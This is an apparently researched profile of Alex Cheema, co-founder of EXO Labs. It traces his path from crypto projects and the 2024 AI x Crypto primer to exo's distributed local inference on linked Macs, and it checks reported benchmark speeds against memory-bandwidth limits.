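# Alex Cheema, co-founder of EXO Labs: education, work and the path to advocating local AI

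## Education, early work and the 2024 primer on AI and cryptography

Alex Cheema is co-founder and chief executive of EXO Labs, a London company that makes open-source software for running large AI models on computers people own. Most people use such models through a company's website or app, and the company decides what the model will answer, what happens to the user's data and how long the service lasts. Cheema wants people to be able to use these models without depending on such a company. In the debate over who controls AI, he first looked to cryptocurrency networks for a solution and later to users' own computers.

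A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the model's predictions. *AI x Crypto Primer* (Baioumy and Cheema, 2024) describes Meta's Llama 2 as two files, one holding 140 gigabytes of weights and the other about 500 lines of code that use them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Llama 2 is called an open-weight model because Meta let people download its weights, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT's to itself.

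Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and engineers measure its speed in tokens per second. Baioumy and Cheema estimate that training a Llama model might cost tens of millions of dollars, while a single inference might cost a fraction of a cent.

In cloud AI, inference happens in a provider's data center, which receives the user's question and sends back the answer. In local AI, the model runs on hardware that the user owns or controls. The face recognition that unlocks an iPhone runs locally, so it works without an internet connection. Cheema gave VentureBeat a more personal example in late 2024. He wanted to ask a model whether any of the day's messages were urgent, without sending them to an outside service.

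### Early work

The account of Cheema's early years comes mainly from two short biographies of the kind that speakers usually write themselves. The fuller one is AI Engineer's *Alex Cheema*, a 2026 page from a conference for programmers. The other is Live Forever Club's *Alex Cheema*, on a website about longevity; the current version dates from May 2025. The two agree, but their agreement is weak evidence if Cheema supplied both.

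At 16, Cheema co-founded a business that made bots, programs that play video games in their owner's place. Live Forever Club ranks the bots among the most popular for Clash of Clans, a mobile strategy game, and RuneScape, an online role-playing game. Neither biography names the business or gives user or revenue figures, so the bots' popularity is hard to judge.

There is better evidence that Cheema studied physics at Oxford. The primer's title page lists him as "Physics Alum" beside a co-author who also studied at Oxford, and VentureBeat, which interviewed him, calls him a physics graduate of the university. Both descriptions may still have come from Cheema himself, and neither includes a college or a year.

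Cheema is next listed as chief technology officer of GamingForGood, now TSG, where he worked on live video streaming and a mobile "play-to-earn" game, which pays its players. He then built trading infrastructure for decentralized finance at Portofino. Decentralized finance replaces banks and exchanges with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers so that no single party can rewrite it.

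VentureBeat describes Cheema's work in these years as distributed systems engineering for crypto companies. Cheema told its reporter that linking several devices to run AI raised very similar problems. The biographies place GamingForGood before Portofino but give no dates for either job or for the Oxford degree, so it is unclear how long Cheema spent in each job or whether any of this work overlapped with the degree.

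### Tanuki and Graphite

*A Review of the 11 Final Projects from ETHGlobal Tokyo Hackathon* (Azuma, 2023) lists Tanuki, one of the side projects, among the finalists. ETHGlobal, which organises programming contests for the Ethereum blockchain, held the Tokyo contest from 14 to 16 April 2023.

Tanuki scored wallets, which are accounts on a blockchain, by their past behavior. Many services already did this, for instance to decide who should get free crypto tokens, but they calculated the scores on their own servers, so outsiders had to trust the result. Tanuki used zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that the result of a calculation is correct without the other repeating it and without revealing private data. A service named Axiom read a wallet's history and added it up in a form that a smart contract could check, and the contract turned the totals into a score. Tanuki's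 makers called it "trustless" because nobody had to trust whoever calculated the totals.

The project's page, *Tanuki*, lists possible uses such as a lender offering better terms to a wallet with a good record, or a social network barring accounts with low scores from posting. All the versions on that page ran on test networks, where no real money changes hands.

Graphite dealt with mathematical graphs, which are points joined by lines, such as wallets joined by the payments between them. Searching a graph can expose wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake demand. Running the search on the blockchain is expensive because smart contracts charge fees for every step of computation. With Graphite, a developer would run the search elsewhere, using a few lines of Python, and give the contract a succinct proof, which is short enough that checking it takes far less computation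 than repeating the search.

The proof language could not handle loops of unknown length, but graph searches normally run until there are no points left to visit. The developers therefore fixed a maximum length and padded shorter inputs with redundant steps. Their prototype could handle graphs of at most ten points.

AI Engineer credits Cheema with both Tanuki and Graphite. Other accounts of the projects do not name their makers, so the size of his share is unknown. Both projects addressed how to rely on a result from somebody else's computer. Any public network that rents out strangers' machines has the same problem, while people who run a model on their own machine hardly face it.

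### HomeDAO and Mohamed Baioumy

In January 2024 Aleph Zero (2024), the organisation behind a blockchain of the same name, announced that it would support Graphite and Tanuki as "nascent projects" in Oxford. The support came through HomeDAO, a group of shared houses for people starting blockchain companies. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organisation, is a body whose members govern it by voting, usually through smart contracts.

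Christ Church's *Jack Chong (2019)* (2022) traces the group to a single "hacker house" that Chong, a student at the college, set up. Blockchain companies and investors sponsored its growth to five houses and paid for the residents' accommodation. HomeDAO dates its launch to November 2022 and describes a close-knit group that held weekly talks, travelled to hackathons together and voted anonymously on each applicant. Tezos Spotlight's *Tezos Foundation Participates in HomeDAO's Inaugural Funding Round*, an announcement on behalf of one of the group's backers, reports that within about a year HomeDAO had housed 25 people and helped seven start-ups, which investors valued at more than $100 million in total.

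Cheema and Mohamed Baioumy both belonged to HomeDAO, and they thank their "fellow HomeDAO members" in the primer. Baioumy had the formal training in AI. According to CoinDesk's speaker biography, *Mohamed Baioumy*, he holds an Oxford doctorate in AI and robotics and had worked on a Dutch moon rover, a hydrogen car and several crypto start-ups.

### The primer's test and its four categories

The 131-page *AI x Crypto Primer*, dated 29 February 2024, is the earliest long statement of Cheema's views. He wrote it with a co-author, and they credit a third person, Arbion Halili, with substantial contributions to the writing, so no particular sentence can be attributed to Cheema with certainty. They wrote for readers in the crypto business, and many of the people they thank for comments worked at crypto companies or invested in them.

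Baioumy and Cheema thought that many projects combined AI and crypto for show. They counted a project as a real combination only if one technology made the other work better. They used "crypto" to mean cryptography in general as well as blockchains. Privasea met their test because it uses encryption to build a model that can process a prompt without the provider reading it. MySentient, an AI companion app, did not. It accepted cryptocurrency because card companies might object to its explicit content, but its use of AI and crypto was otherwise unconnected.

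For projects that pass, the authors ask which technology helps the other, and whether the help is internal or external. Internal help changes the other technology's own techniques, while external help supports them from outside without changing them.

| Kind of help | Example | Main obstacle, according to Baioumy and Cheema |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto helps AI, internally | Privasea's model for encrypted prompts | Making the cryptography work at scale |
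| Crypto helps AI, externally | Bittensor, which pays people to contribute data | Designing the payments well |
| AI helps crypto, internally | An AI agent on a blockchain that governs a DAO | Engineering |
| AI helps crypto, externally | Dorsa, which uses AI to find flaws in smart contracts | Few AI engineers work in crypto |

Flock.io falls into two of these categories. It trains a model across several servers so that people can contribute their data without revealing it. This changes how training works, so crypto helps AI internally, and Baioumy and Cheema consider it a new capability. Crypto also helps externally, because Flock.io pays contributors in crypto tokens and uses smart contracts to fine anyone who sabotages the training. Baioumy and Cheema concede that ordinary money could pay the contributors too, but they consider crypto more efficient.

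The concession reveals a weakness in the test, which does not specify how much a payment system must do before it interlocks with the AI. Payment in crypto does not qualify MySentient, yet the authors list "payment rails for AI agents" among the ways crypto helps AI.

Cheema's contribution is most visible in the primer's proposal for AI voting, which links to demonstration code in his account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Members of a DAO tire of voting on every proposal, so each would have an agent that votes according to their stated values and refers uncertain cases back to them. The primer includes a short smart contract that sends a proposal to a language model and converts the reply into a vote for, a vote against or an abstention.

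### Deepfakes and the fear of concentrated control

Baioumy and Cheema's longest argument about the dangers of AI concerns deepfakes, which are images, sound and video that AI fabricates to look or sound real. They begin with cases from the preceding weeks. A fake recording of President Biden's voice had discouraged Democrats from voting in a primary, and a finance worker had lost $25 million to fraudsters who imitated colleagues on a video call. A website was generating pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each, and some had passed the checks at OKX, a crypto exchange. Baioumy and Cheema expect that video will no longer be trusted as evidence and that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

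They doubted that trained eyes, detection software or watermarks could keep up, and preferred to prove what is real. A camera with a tamper-proof chip would sign each photograph, a blockchain would record when it first appeared, and a zero-knowledge proof would account for later edits. They acknowledged that a fraudster can point a signing camera at a screen, and that a blockchain cannot stop a deceptive picture from appearing. They were also promoting work from their own circle. Their example of a tool for proving edits to audio was ZK Microphone, which Tezos Spotlight lists among the hackathon wins of HomeDAO members.

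They worry about concentrated control as much as forgery. They fear that rules making it harder to train powerful models would give the largest companies a monopoly, and cite Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In a chapter on Google and Amazon, they discuss future agents that buy goods and arrange travel for their users. If a few companies owned the most popular agents, those companies could change the agents' behavior with little accountability. The authors propose agents on a blockchain instead, which outsiders could audit.

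### Crypto as the way to open AI

This argument appears most fully in section 3.4, which the authors labelled a draft. They predict that a few companies will control AI with the intellectual abilities of a human, "the most powerful tool mankind has ever created". They propose open-source AI as a counterweight, since it would let more people compete with those companies and developers could adapt models to their own needs.

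Baioumy and Cheema also expect open-source AI to be safer, because lower barriers would bring in more good people to oppose the bad ones. This is the weakest step in their argument, since the same low barriers let in bad people too. In their chapter on deepfakes, they observe that open-source deepfake tools have already spread and that someone will always find a way to abuse them. They also count it as an advantage that governments would find open-source AI hard to regulate, but don't consider what that would mean for such abuse.

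They then say that open-source AI lacks talent, computing power and data, and propose a crypto-based remedy for each. To attract talent, a group called the AGI Guild had devised a license under which companies worth more than $1 million must buy a stake in a crypto token, which goes to the developers who contributed. For data, they point to Grass, a browser extension that collects material from the web and rewards its users with crypto tokens. Websites find this collection harder to block because it is spread across many users' addresses.

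The primer's remedy for computing power is a decentralized network of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. "Decentralized" here means a public network of strangers' machines, whose owners earn crypto tokens for lending them. The authors argue elsewhere that AI improves mainly through more computation, and name Akash, GPUNet and io.net as companies that aim to supply it. In section 3.4 they reason that cloud companies can turn developers away or raise prices, whereas a crypto network is open to all and gives developers bargaining power. Their conclusion that developers can "freely use as much compute as they need" does not follow, because an open network still has only the chips its members bring, and somebody has to pay for them. The authors had just noted that GPUs are expensive and come almost entirely from one company, Nvidia.

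In their appendix, they also explain that training is hard to spread over many machines because each adjustment of the weights depends on the last. Inference takes less computation and is easier to divide. They suggest in a highlighted note that it might suit "small idle compute (e.g. laptops and phones)", but they do not develop the idea in that passage. Cheema and Baioumy founded EXO Labs the following month.

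## Founding EXO Labs and the first Mac clusters, 2024 to early 2025

Cheema told VentureBeat in November 2024 that EXO Labs began as "just a curiosity". He had been doing machine-learning research on an old MacBook, and his experiments took too long. He wondered whether he could spread the work over his other devices and some old ones from friends, so that a day-long job would finish in a few hours. The slow links between the devices then became the main difficulty, one he recognized from his crypto jobs. *Transparent Benchmarks*, an EXO Labs blog post, gives much the same account but refers to "a few university students" rather than Cheema alone.

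Mohamed Baioumy's CoinDesk biography gives a more political purpose, saying he co-founded the company mainly "to decentralize control over AI". The two accounts are compatible, since Cheema's describes how the software started and Baioumy's describes what the company is for. But Cheema's account doesn't mention that he was already concerned about who would control AI. The primer, finished a month before the founding in March 2024, warned that a few companies would control it. In July 2024 Cheema wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that he did not want all AI to run in "a giant datacenter controlled by one company".

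VentureBeat credits both founders with developing the exo software, and no public account describes how they divided the work. Cheema answered users' questions on Hacker News as the code's author and maintainer. By November the company had raised an undisclosed sum from private investors and was offering to install exo on Macs for businesses willing to experiment. VentureBeat initially reported that Cheema was based in Dubai, where he was only visiting. It corrected the article, but reposts such as OODA Loop's still contain the error.

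### The open-source release

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, exo's public code repository dates from 24 June 2024. VentureBeat puts the release in July. EXO Labs chose the GNU General Public License, which permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes the software, modified or not, to provide the source code. By 2026 EXO Labs had switched to the Apache 2.0 license, which allows a company to build exo into a product without publishing its changes.

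In its 2024 instructions for exo, EXO Labs told users to "forget expensive NVIDIA GPUs" and promised that the software could combine iPhones, iPads, Android phones, Macs and Linux machines. It was not yet ready for all of these. Cheema acknowledged on Hacker News that the team had tested it mostly on MacBooks and Mac Minis, and that the version written in Swift, Apple's programming language, was broken. He had not expected so much attention so soon, and hoped to make exo as simple to run as Dropbox within three months.

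According to a discussion among Tom's Hardware readers, an early demonstration ran Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on a mix of two phones, an iPad, two MacBooks and two Nvidia graphics cards. One reader objected that the same money would buy a very good AI chip. The objection is weaker for people who already own the devices, but few households have two spare top-end graphics cards.

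By May 2025 about 28,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is a way of bookmarking it, and by August 2026 it had about 47,000 stars. Stars measure interest but are a poor measure of how many people ran models with it.

### One model on several machines

A language model passes each token through a long series of layers. EXO Labs designed exo to split these layers among devices, giving each a consecutive run and assigning more layers to devices with more memory. Each device runs its layers and sends the result to the next, until the last one produces a token and the process repeats. In this method, called pipeline parallelism, the weights stay in place and only the intermediate results travel between devices. Cheema put the size of these results at about 32 kilobytes for Llama 3 70B.

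A Hacker News user asked whether this would allow a worldwide network like SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Cheema replied that the results were small enough to send but that internet delays would be too long. If each of five hops took 50 milliseconds, every token would spend a quarter of a second in transit. "That's why we're starting with local networks", he wrote. In the primer, he and Baioumy had put their hopes in networks of strangers' machines. At first he kept to local networks for an engineering reason, and the word "starting" suggests he had not given up on a larger network. He told another user that he eventually wanted people in an office or at a conference to be able to pool their devices.

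A drawback of pipeline parallelism is that while one device works on a token, the others wait. A Hacker News user who linked two MacBook Pros got exactly the same speed as with one. EXO Labs later measured the effect with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to fit on a single Mac. One machine produced 49.3 tokens per second, while three together produced 39.7 because the network added delays. With several requests at once, all three machines could stay busy, and they reached a combined 108.8 tokens per second.

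So extra machines helped someone with many documents to summarize. In a single conversation, they helped by adding memory, which made it possible to run a model too large for any one of them. Cheema told VentureBeat that adding devices was the only real way to get more tokens per second, but this was not true for single requests to exo at that time.

### Memory and speed

Two short calculations explain most of what the early clusters could do:

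- memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8
- highest possible tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes. Quantizing them to 4 bits reduces this to about 203 gigabytes, which is more than the 128 gigabytes of memory in the largest MacBook Pro then on sale, but less than the combined memory of two.

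Llama 405B is a dense model, so the processor must read all 203 gigabytes of weights for every token. The fastest MacBook Pro of the time, with an M3 Max chip, could read 400 gigabytes per second. Two such machines would each need about a quarter of a second to read half of the weights, and the second could not begin until the first had finished. Together they could generate at most 2 tokens per second, before any network delay.

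The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights from memory, and EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* explains how to compare the two. The newer M4 Max chip performs about 34 trillion operations per second, and each weight needs roughly two, so it could process 17 trillion weights per second. Its memory delivers only 546 gigabytes per second, or about 1.1 trillion 4-bit weights, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. A data center can avoid this wait by answering many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

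Apple's computers suit a single user because their graphics processors share one large memory with the rest of the machine. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, reads from memory almost twice as fast as Apple's M4 Max chip and calculates about ten times as fast, but it has only 24 gigabytes of memory.

### How fast did Llama 405B run?

Before the model came out, Cheema announced on X that two MacBooks and a Mac Studio, Apple's larger desktop computer, could run it without an H100, Nvidia's data-center chip, according to the text preserved in *Posted on X by Alex Cheema*. He soon ran it on just two MacBook Pros. *三台Mac Studio跑模型* (2024), a Chinese-language blog post of 31 July, describes his post about this as viral.

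VentureBeat reported that the two laptops ran the model at "more than 5 tok/second". Cheema recalled only two tokens per second in a conference panel two years later, and said this "wasn't useful" (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026, *State of the Union*). At that speed, a 300-word answer takes more than three minutes.

The lower figure is far more credible because it matches the limit for 4-bit weights, and Cheema had no reason to understate his own result. Even if both laptops had read their weights at the same time, which exo did not then do, they could not have passed 4 tokens per second. Reading in turn, they would have needed weights of about 1.6 bits to reach 5. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens for the large one to check together, could also raise the limit, but VentureBeat does not mention it.

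The higher figure may have come from the way exo counted. In August 2024 the same Chinese blogger ran a 4-bit Llama 405B on three Mac Studios, after tests with two kept failing. *三台Mac Studio等于4块H100* (2024) reports that exo first displayed 4 tokens per second, then 7.3 after some work on the network. The fastest Mac Studio of that year could read 800 gigabytes per second from memory, enough for about 4 tokens per second with this model. Four H100s running another program, Ollama, also displayed 7.3 but felt faster to the blogger, who suspected that the two programs calculated speed differently.

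### Mac Minis in late 2024

Cheema connected four Mac Minis and a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip for the demonstration that drew VentureBeat's attention. The cluster ran Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a programming model from Alibaba, at 18 tokens per second and Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at 8. VentureBeat put the cluster's cost at around $5,000, compared with $25,000 to $30,000 for one H100.

The prices in the article add up to only $3,995, and it appears to have listed cheaper machines than Cheema used. It prices the Minis at $599 each, the price of the basic model. heise online's *Local AI* describes the Nemotron cluster as four Minis with the faster M4 Pro chip, which cost at least 1,649 euros each in Germany. Memory bandwidth supports heise online's description. Nemotron at 4 bits fills 35 gigabytes, which must be read for each token. A basic Mini reads 120 gigabytes per second, enough for at most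 3.4 tokens per second. The M4 Pro reads 273, enough for up to 7.8, which is close to the reported 8.

The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks. If Cheema used 4-bit weights, the model needed about 16 gigabytes, so the MacBook Pro could have held it without the Minis, and the laptop's memory was fast enough to generate up to 33 tokens per second. The comparison with the H100 is also limited, because that chip reads memory several times faster than any of these Macs and can serve many people at once.

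Cheema thought that four Minis might eventually run Nemotron at 30 tokens per second. They could reach roughly that speed if all four read their weights at the same time, which would require dividing the model differently. He also told his followers that a single Mac Studio with next-generation chips would probably be faster than the cluster and use less power.

### DeepSeek and the two Mac Studios

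At the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Which ones it will use can't be known in advance, so the whole model must stay in memory, but the processor reads only a small part of it for each token. This suits computers with a lot of moderately fast memory.

EXO Labs tested V3 and two dense models on eight M4 Pro Mac Minis with a combined 512 gigabytes of memory. The table compares the results with the limits set by the M4 Pro's bandwidth.

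| Model (4-bit) | Read per token | Limit, tokens per second | Measured by EXO Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | 7.8 | 3.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 18.5 GB | 14.8 | 5.37 |

The largest model was the fastest but fell furthest below its limit, probably because passing results among eight machines takes up a larger share of the time when there is less data to read. Cheema said in 2026 that DeepSeek's models were a turning point for him because they made very large models usable on hardware he already had. Laptops benefited later, and Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* dates the jump in what a top MacBook Pro could run to August 2025, when smaller mixture-of-experts models arrived.

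In March 2025 Apple provided Cheema with two Mac Studios, each with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes of memory. Within a day he had linked them and was running the full DeepSeek R1, according to Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. R1 is the same size as V3 and reasons at length before answering. The hardware cost over $20,000, and Gruber knew of no other way to run the full model for close to that price.

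DeepSeek published the full R1 model with mostly 8-bit weights. *A weekend with Apple’s Mac Studio with M3 Ultra* (Weinbach, 2025) gives its size as about 685 gigabytes, too much for one Mac Studio. A 4-bit version does fit on one, and AppleInsider reports a test in which it ran at 17 to 18 tokens per second. Three older Mac Studios could also run a 4-bit version. In *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, the programmer Willison priced them at $16,797 and pointed to instructions that used Apple's own software instead of exo. Cheema's second machine therefore let him run the model at higher precision, which may improve the answers, but did not make them faster.

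DeepSeek R1 ran at 11 tokens per second at 8 bits, with about 20 possible in theory, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's repost *Can Apple’s M3 Ultra Mac Studio Run Full‑Scale DeepSeek R1*, which links to Cheema's announcement. The theoretical figure is plausible because the M3 Ultra reads 819 gigabytes per second and R1 must read about 37 gigabytes for each token. Lobsterpack's *Exo turns a stack of Macs into one AI supercomputer* reports a separate test on two Mac Studios that began at 18.6 tokens per second but dropped to 6.4 once the text reached about 13,000 tokens. Willison explains that long conversations slow a model down because it must read its stored record of all the earlier text for each new token.

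Within a year, EXO Labs went from using friends' old devices to using new machines costing as much as a car. This weakened the argument about putting idle hardware to use, and the case for local AI then depended more on what owners could do with a model once they had it.

### Cheema's reasons in 2024

Cheema told VentureBeat that he wanted "people to own their models and control what they're doing". Training was already limited to the few companies that could afford it, and he objected that running the models was centralized as well. He argued that when models run only in huge data centers, their users lose control and cannot see what is happening. Owning the hardware lets users decide which version runs and where their data goes, but it gives them little insight into why a model answers as it does, because its weights are equally hard to interpret on any computer.

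Several people on Hacker News doubted that the benefits justified the trouble. Hosted models were better and often cheap or free, and one programmer pointed out that it is easy to write software that switches providers if one withdraws its service. Switching addresses the fear of depending on a single company, provided that competitors remain, but it does not protect privacy, because every provider still receives the user's text. Cheema's example of the urgent messages was about privacy, and by November he had already given his own messages to a local model.

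## Making linked machines faster, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 EXO Labs could run very large models on linked Macs, but extra machines still did little to speed up a single conversation. To fix this, the company worked over the next year on giving each phase of inference to the machine best suited to it, and on having all the machines work on each layer of a model together.

In a 2025 conference talk, *Large Scale AI on Apple Silicon*, Cheema explained why he thought researchers overlook good ideas. He began with two stories that he linked to a 1970s talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. In the first, Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge, and for years physicists who got a different value assumed they had made a mistake and adjusted their results towards his. In the second, an experimenter trying to work out how rats kept finding the same door in a corridor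 ruled out paint, smell and lighting before discovering that they recognized the sound of the floor. He covered the floor with sand to prevent this, but other researchers ignored his method and kept to their own.

Cheema saw the same inertia in AI and blamed much of it on hardware. In 2020, the AI researcher Sara Hooker had named this problem the "hardware lottery", meaning that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software people already have. In one experiment, a team trained a neural network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Less than a year later, another team got the same result in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. Cheema thought language models were creating a similar lottery among programming languages. They write Python best, so more people use Python, and it would be hard for a better new language to catch on.

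The hardware lottery is a good reason to test neglected machines, but it doesn't show that a particular neglected idea will work, because engineers neglect bad ideas too. Cheema's test case was a new optimizer, the rule for how much to change each weight during training. He said it would be twice as efficient per operation as Adam, the usual choice, but would need much more memory. He estimated that Apple's chips have around 20 times as much memory relative to their computing power as Nvidia's, so they could provide it.

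The work came out as *Towards Large Scale Training on Apple Silicon*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. It describes an optimizer named KPOP, which applies Adam's rule to combinations of weights instead of to each weight separately, and needs extra memory to track those combinations. According to the abstract, KPOP outperforms AdamW, a common version of Adam, and the researchers trained language models on clusters of 2 to 16 Macs. The claimed twofold gain does not appear in the abstract.

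*Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by outsiders, compared Macs with an H100 at fine-tuning a model with 9 billion weights, which means training it further on new material. Four Mac Studios processed 1,210 tokens per second, against 1,045 for one H100. The Macs cost about $40,000 together and the H100 about $30,000 without a computer around it, so the Macs had no clear advantage in speed for the price. They did have more memory. A single Mac could train on a text of 17,408 tokens, which needs more than the H100's 80 gigabytes. The researchers used a simpler optimizer than KPOP, so they did not test Cheema's claim about it.

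### From public networks to private clusters

Answering a question after the talk, Cheema said EXO Labs was leaving untrusted public networks to others, and suggested Prime Intellect and Hyperbolic. He said there was enough to do for now on private clusters, "where you have a fully trusted setup".

Decentralized AI now meant many separate clusters, each serving whoever could afford it, which was much narrower than the public network in the primer. Someone who owns every machine in a cluster does not need to pay strangers, check their results or punish cheats. But a private cluster does not help the developers the public network was meant for, who could not get enough chips of their own.

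Cheema remained open to owners sharing their hardware. *Frontier AI at Home (literally)* (Cheema, 2026) describes a workshop where someone asked about renting out a cluster's idle time. Another person recalled that industrial operators had pushed home miners out of cryptocurrency mining. Cheema replied that a home AI machine is useful to its owner before it earns anything, and was skeptical of businesses that exist only to pay people for lending hardware. He preferred the idea of selling finished tasks with a 24-hour deadline. Each cluster would run a whole model by itself, which would avoid the internet delays that had put him off a worldwide network in 2024. He thought this would be worth doing only once very many people owned capable machines.

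Even trusted machines go to sleep or lose their connection. Cheema said in 2025 that Apple's software for linking Macs was fast, but that one lost connection would break it. EXO Labs therefore rebuilt exo around an ordered log of every event in the cluster. A machine that joins late replays the log to catch up.

During the workshop, someone in the audience offered a MacBook for the cluster. It did not appear over Wi-Fi, so the team connected a cable. The laptop had a slightly different version of macOS from the other machines, its owner had not switched on the fast connection, and exo did not find the models already on its disk. The laptop eventually joined and ran a very small model, but exo was still far from the simplicity Cheema had hoped for in 2024.

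### Prefill on one machine, decode on another

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores the results in a record called the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using the cache for each. Prefill handles many tokens together, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. Decode speed for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, as the early Mac clusters showed.

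*NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, an EXO Labs blog post from October 2025, describes linking Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, to a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip. The Spark calculates about four times as fast as the Mac, but the Mac reads from memory three times as fast. The company gave prefill to the Spark and decode to the Mac, and tested the pair with Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of 8,192 tokens.

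| Setup | Prefill | Writing 32 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark alone | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| Mac Studio alone | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The "4x" in the title is roughly right only for the prefill phase. The answer was only about 25 words long. At the same speeds, a 500-token answer would take 14.8 seconds with both machines and 18.9 seconds with the Mac alone, so the pair would be only 1.3 times as fast.

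The Spark must also send the KV cache to the Mac, which takes time. EXO Labs hid this delay by sending each layer's cache while the Spark worked on the next layer. Longer prompts make the delay easier to hide because the amount of calculation grows faster than the cache. The company estimated that, with this model, an ordinary 10-gigabit network cable would be fast enough to hide the whole delay for prompts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The test prompt was shorter, yet the total in the table includes no transfer time. Either the 10,000-token estimate is too high or EXO Labs added up separate measurements.

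At the 2026 workshop, Cheema's team tried the same split live with a Spark and a MacBook. At first the cache went over Wi-Fi, which was too slow, and a network error interrupted one attempt. When the split worked, the pair processed and summarized a research paper in 4.8 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds for the MacBook alone, a speedup of about 1.5 times. Cheema pointed out that a prompt such as "hello" would gain almost nothing, because it needs hardly any prefill.

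EXO Labs promised in the blog post that exo 1.0 would handle all this automatically. According to Ziskind (2026), in *I Plugged a DGX Spark and Mac Together... and Didn’t Expect This*, the company had still not released the feature by May 2026, and users in *DGX Spark + RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, agreed. The instructions that EXO Labs published with the new version say that on Linux, the Spark's operating system, exo ran only on the main processor and left the GPU idle, which explains part of the problem.

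Ziskind, who reviews hardware on YouTube, used unfinished code from outside contributors and had an AI agent install it, which took days. With a slow network adapter, sending the cache for a 25,000-token prompt took 25 seconds. A much faster network card solved that problem, but with Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Spark raised prefill speed only from 1,420 to 1,584 tokens per second and reduced decode speed from 106 to 84. For answers longer than about 120 tokens, the Mac would have finished sooner on its own. The Mac's prefill speed was close to what EXO Labs had measured, but the Spark's was less than a third of the company's figure, so the unfinished code may explain the Spark's slow speed.

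With Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model, the Spark more than doubled the Mac's prefill speed, while decode fell from 29 to 23 tokens per second. Ziskind also reports 23 for the Spark alone, which would make the Mac unnecessary. That figure is doubtful because, at the 16-bit precision he describes, the Spark would have to read 64 gigabytes for each token, and its memory can do that only about four times a second. He concluded that buyers would probably do better with one powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 6000, than with both machines.

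### Tensor parallelism and RDMA

The second remedy, tensor parallelism, made more difference to people with several Macs. In the pipeline method of 2024, the machines took turns. Tensor parallelism splits the work inside each layer, so all the machines calculate at once and each reads only its share of the weights. They must pause many times for every token to combine their partial results.

Cheema explained the cost with a short sum. In a model with 60 layers, the machines synchronize twice per layer, and each exchange between Macs used to take about 0.3 milliseconds:

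- 60 layers × 2 synchronizations × 0.3 ms = 36 ms per token

This delay alone would limit the cluster to 28 tokens per second. If one machine could produce a token in 40 milliseconds, four would be slower because they would need 10 milliseconds to calculate and 36 to synchronize.

The solution was RDMA, or remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory with very little delay. Ordinary networking takes much longer because each message passes through several layers of software. Apple added a limited form of RDMA over Thunderbolt 5 cables in macOS 26.2. Cheema reported that it cut the delay for each exchange to a few millionths of a second, which brings the total below 1 millisecond per token. The four machines in the example would then be almost four times as fast as one. EXO Labs claims speedups of up to 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four.

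Measurements by Huang and colleagues support the main point, though they show a tenfold improvement where Cheema had spoken of a hundredfold one. A small message took 21 millionths of a second with RDMA and 211 over Ethernet. In Cheema's example, the RDMA delays would add up to about 2.6 milliseconds per token, which is still small. Each Thunderbolt link carried only a quarter of its advertised 80 gigabits per second. This matters for training, but less for inference, where the machines exchange only 8 to 16 kilobytes at a time.

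Apple deserves much of the credit, since it wrote the RDMA support and a library that uses it to run models across Macs. EXO Labs made the technique easier to use. Apple's library needs a file that lists which port leads to which machine, while exo detects the connections and determines how to divide the model.

### Independent tests

Two reviewers published tests on 18 December 2025, the day exo 1.0 came out. Both used four Mac Studios, worth just under $40,000 in total, with a combined 1.5 terabytes of memory. Apple had lent them the machines, so the tests were tied to Apple's publicity, though they were independent of EXO Labs.

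In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) compared exo with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally that did not yet support RDMA. With Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp slowed down as he added machines, while exo sped up, reaching 32 tokens per second on all four Macs. Exo also ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights that is too large for one Mac, at about 30 tokens per second. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) ran Kimi at 25 tokens per second with RDMA and 5 without it.

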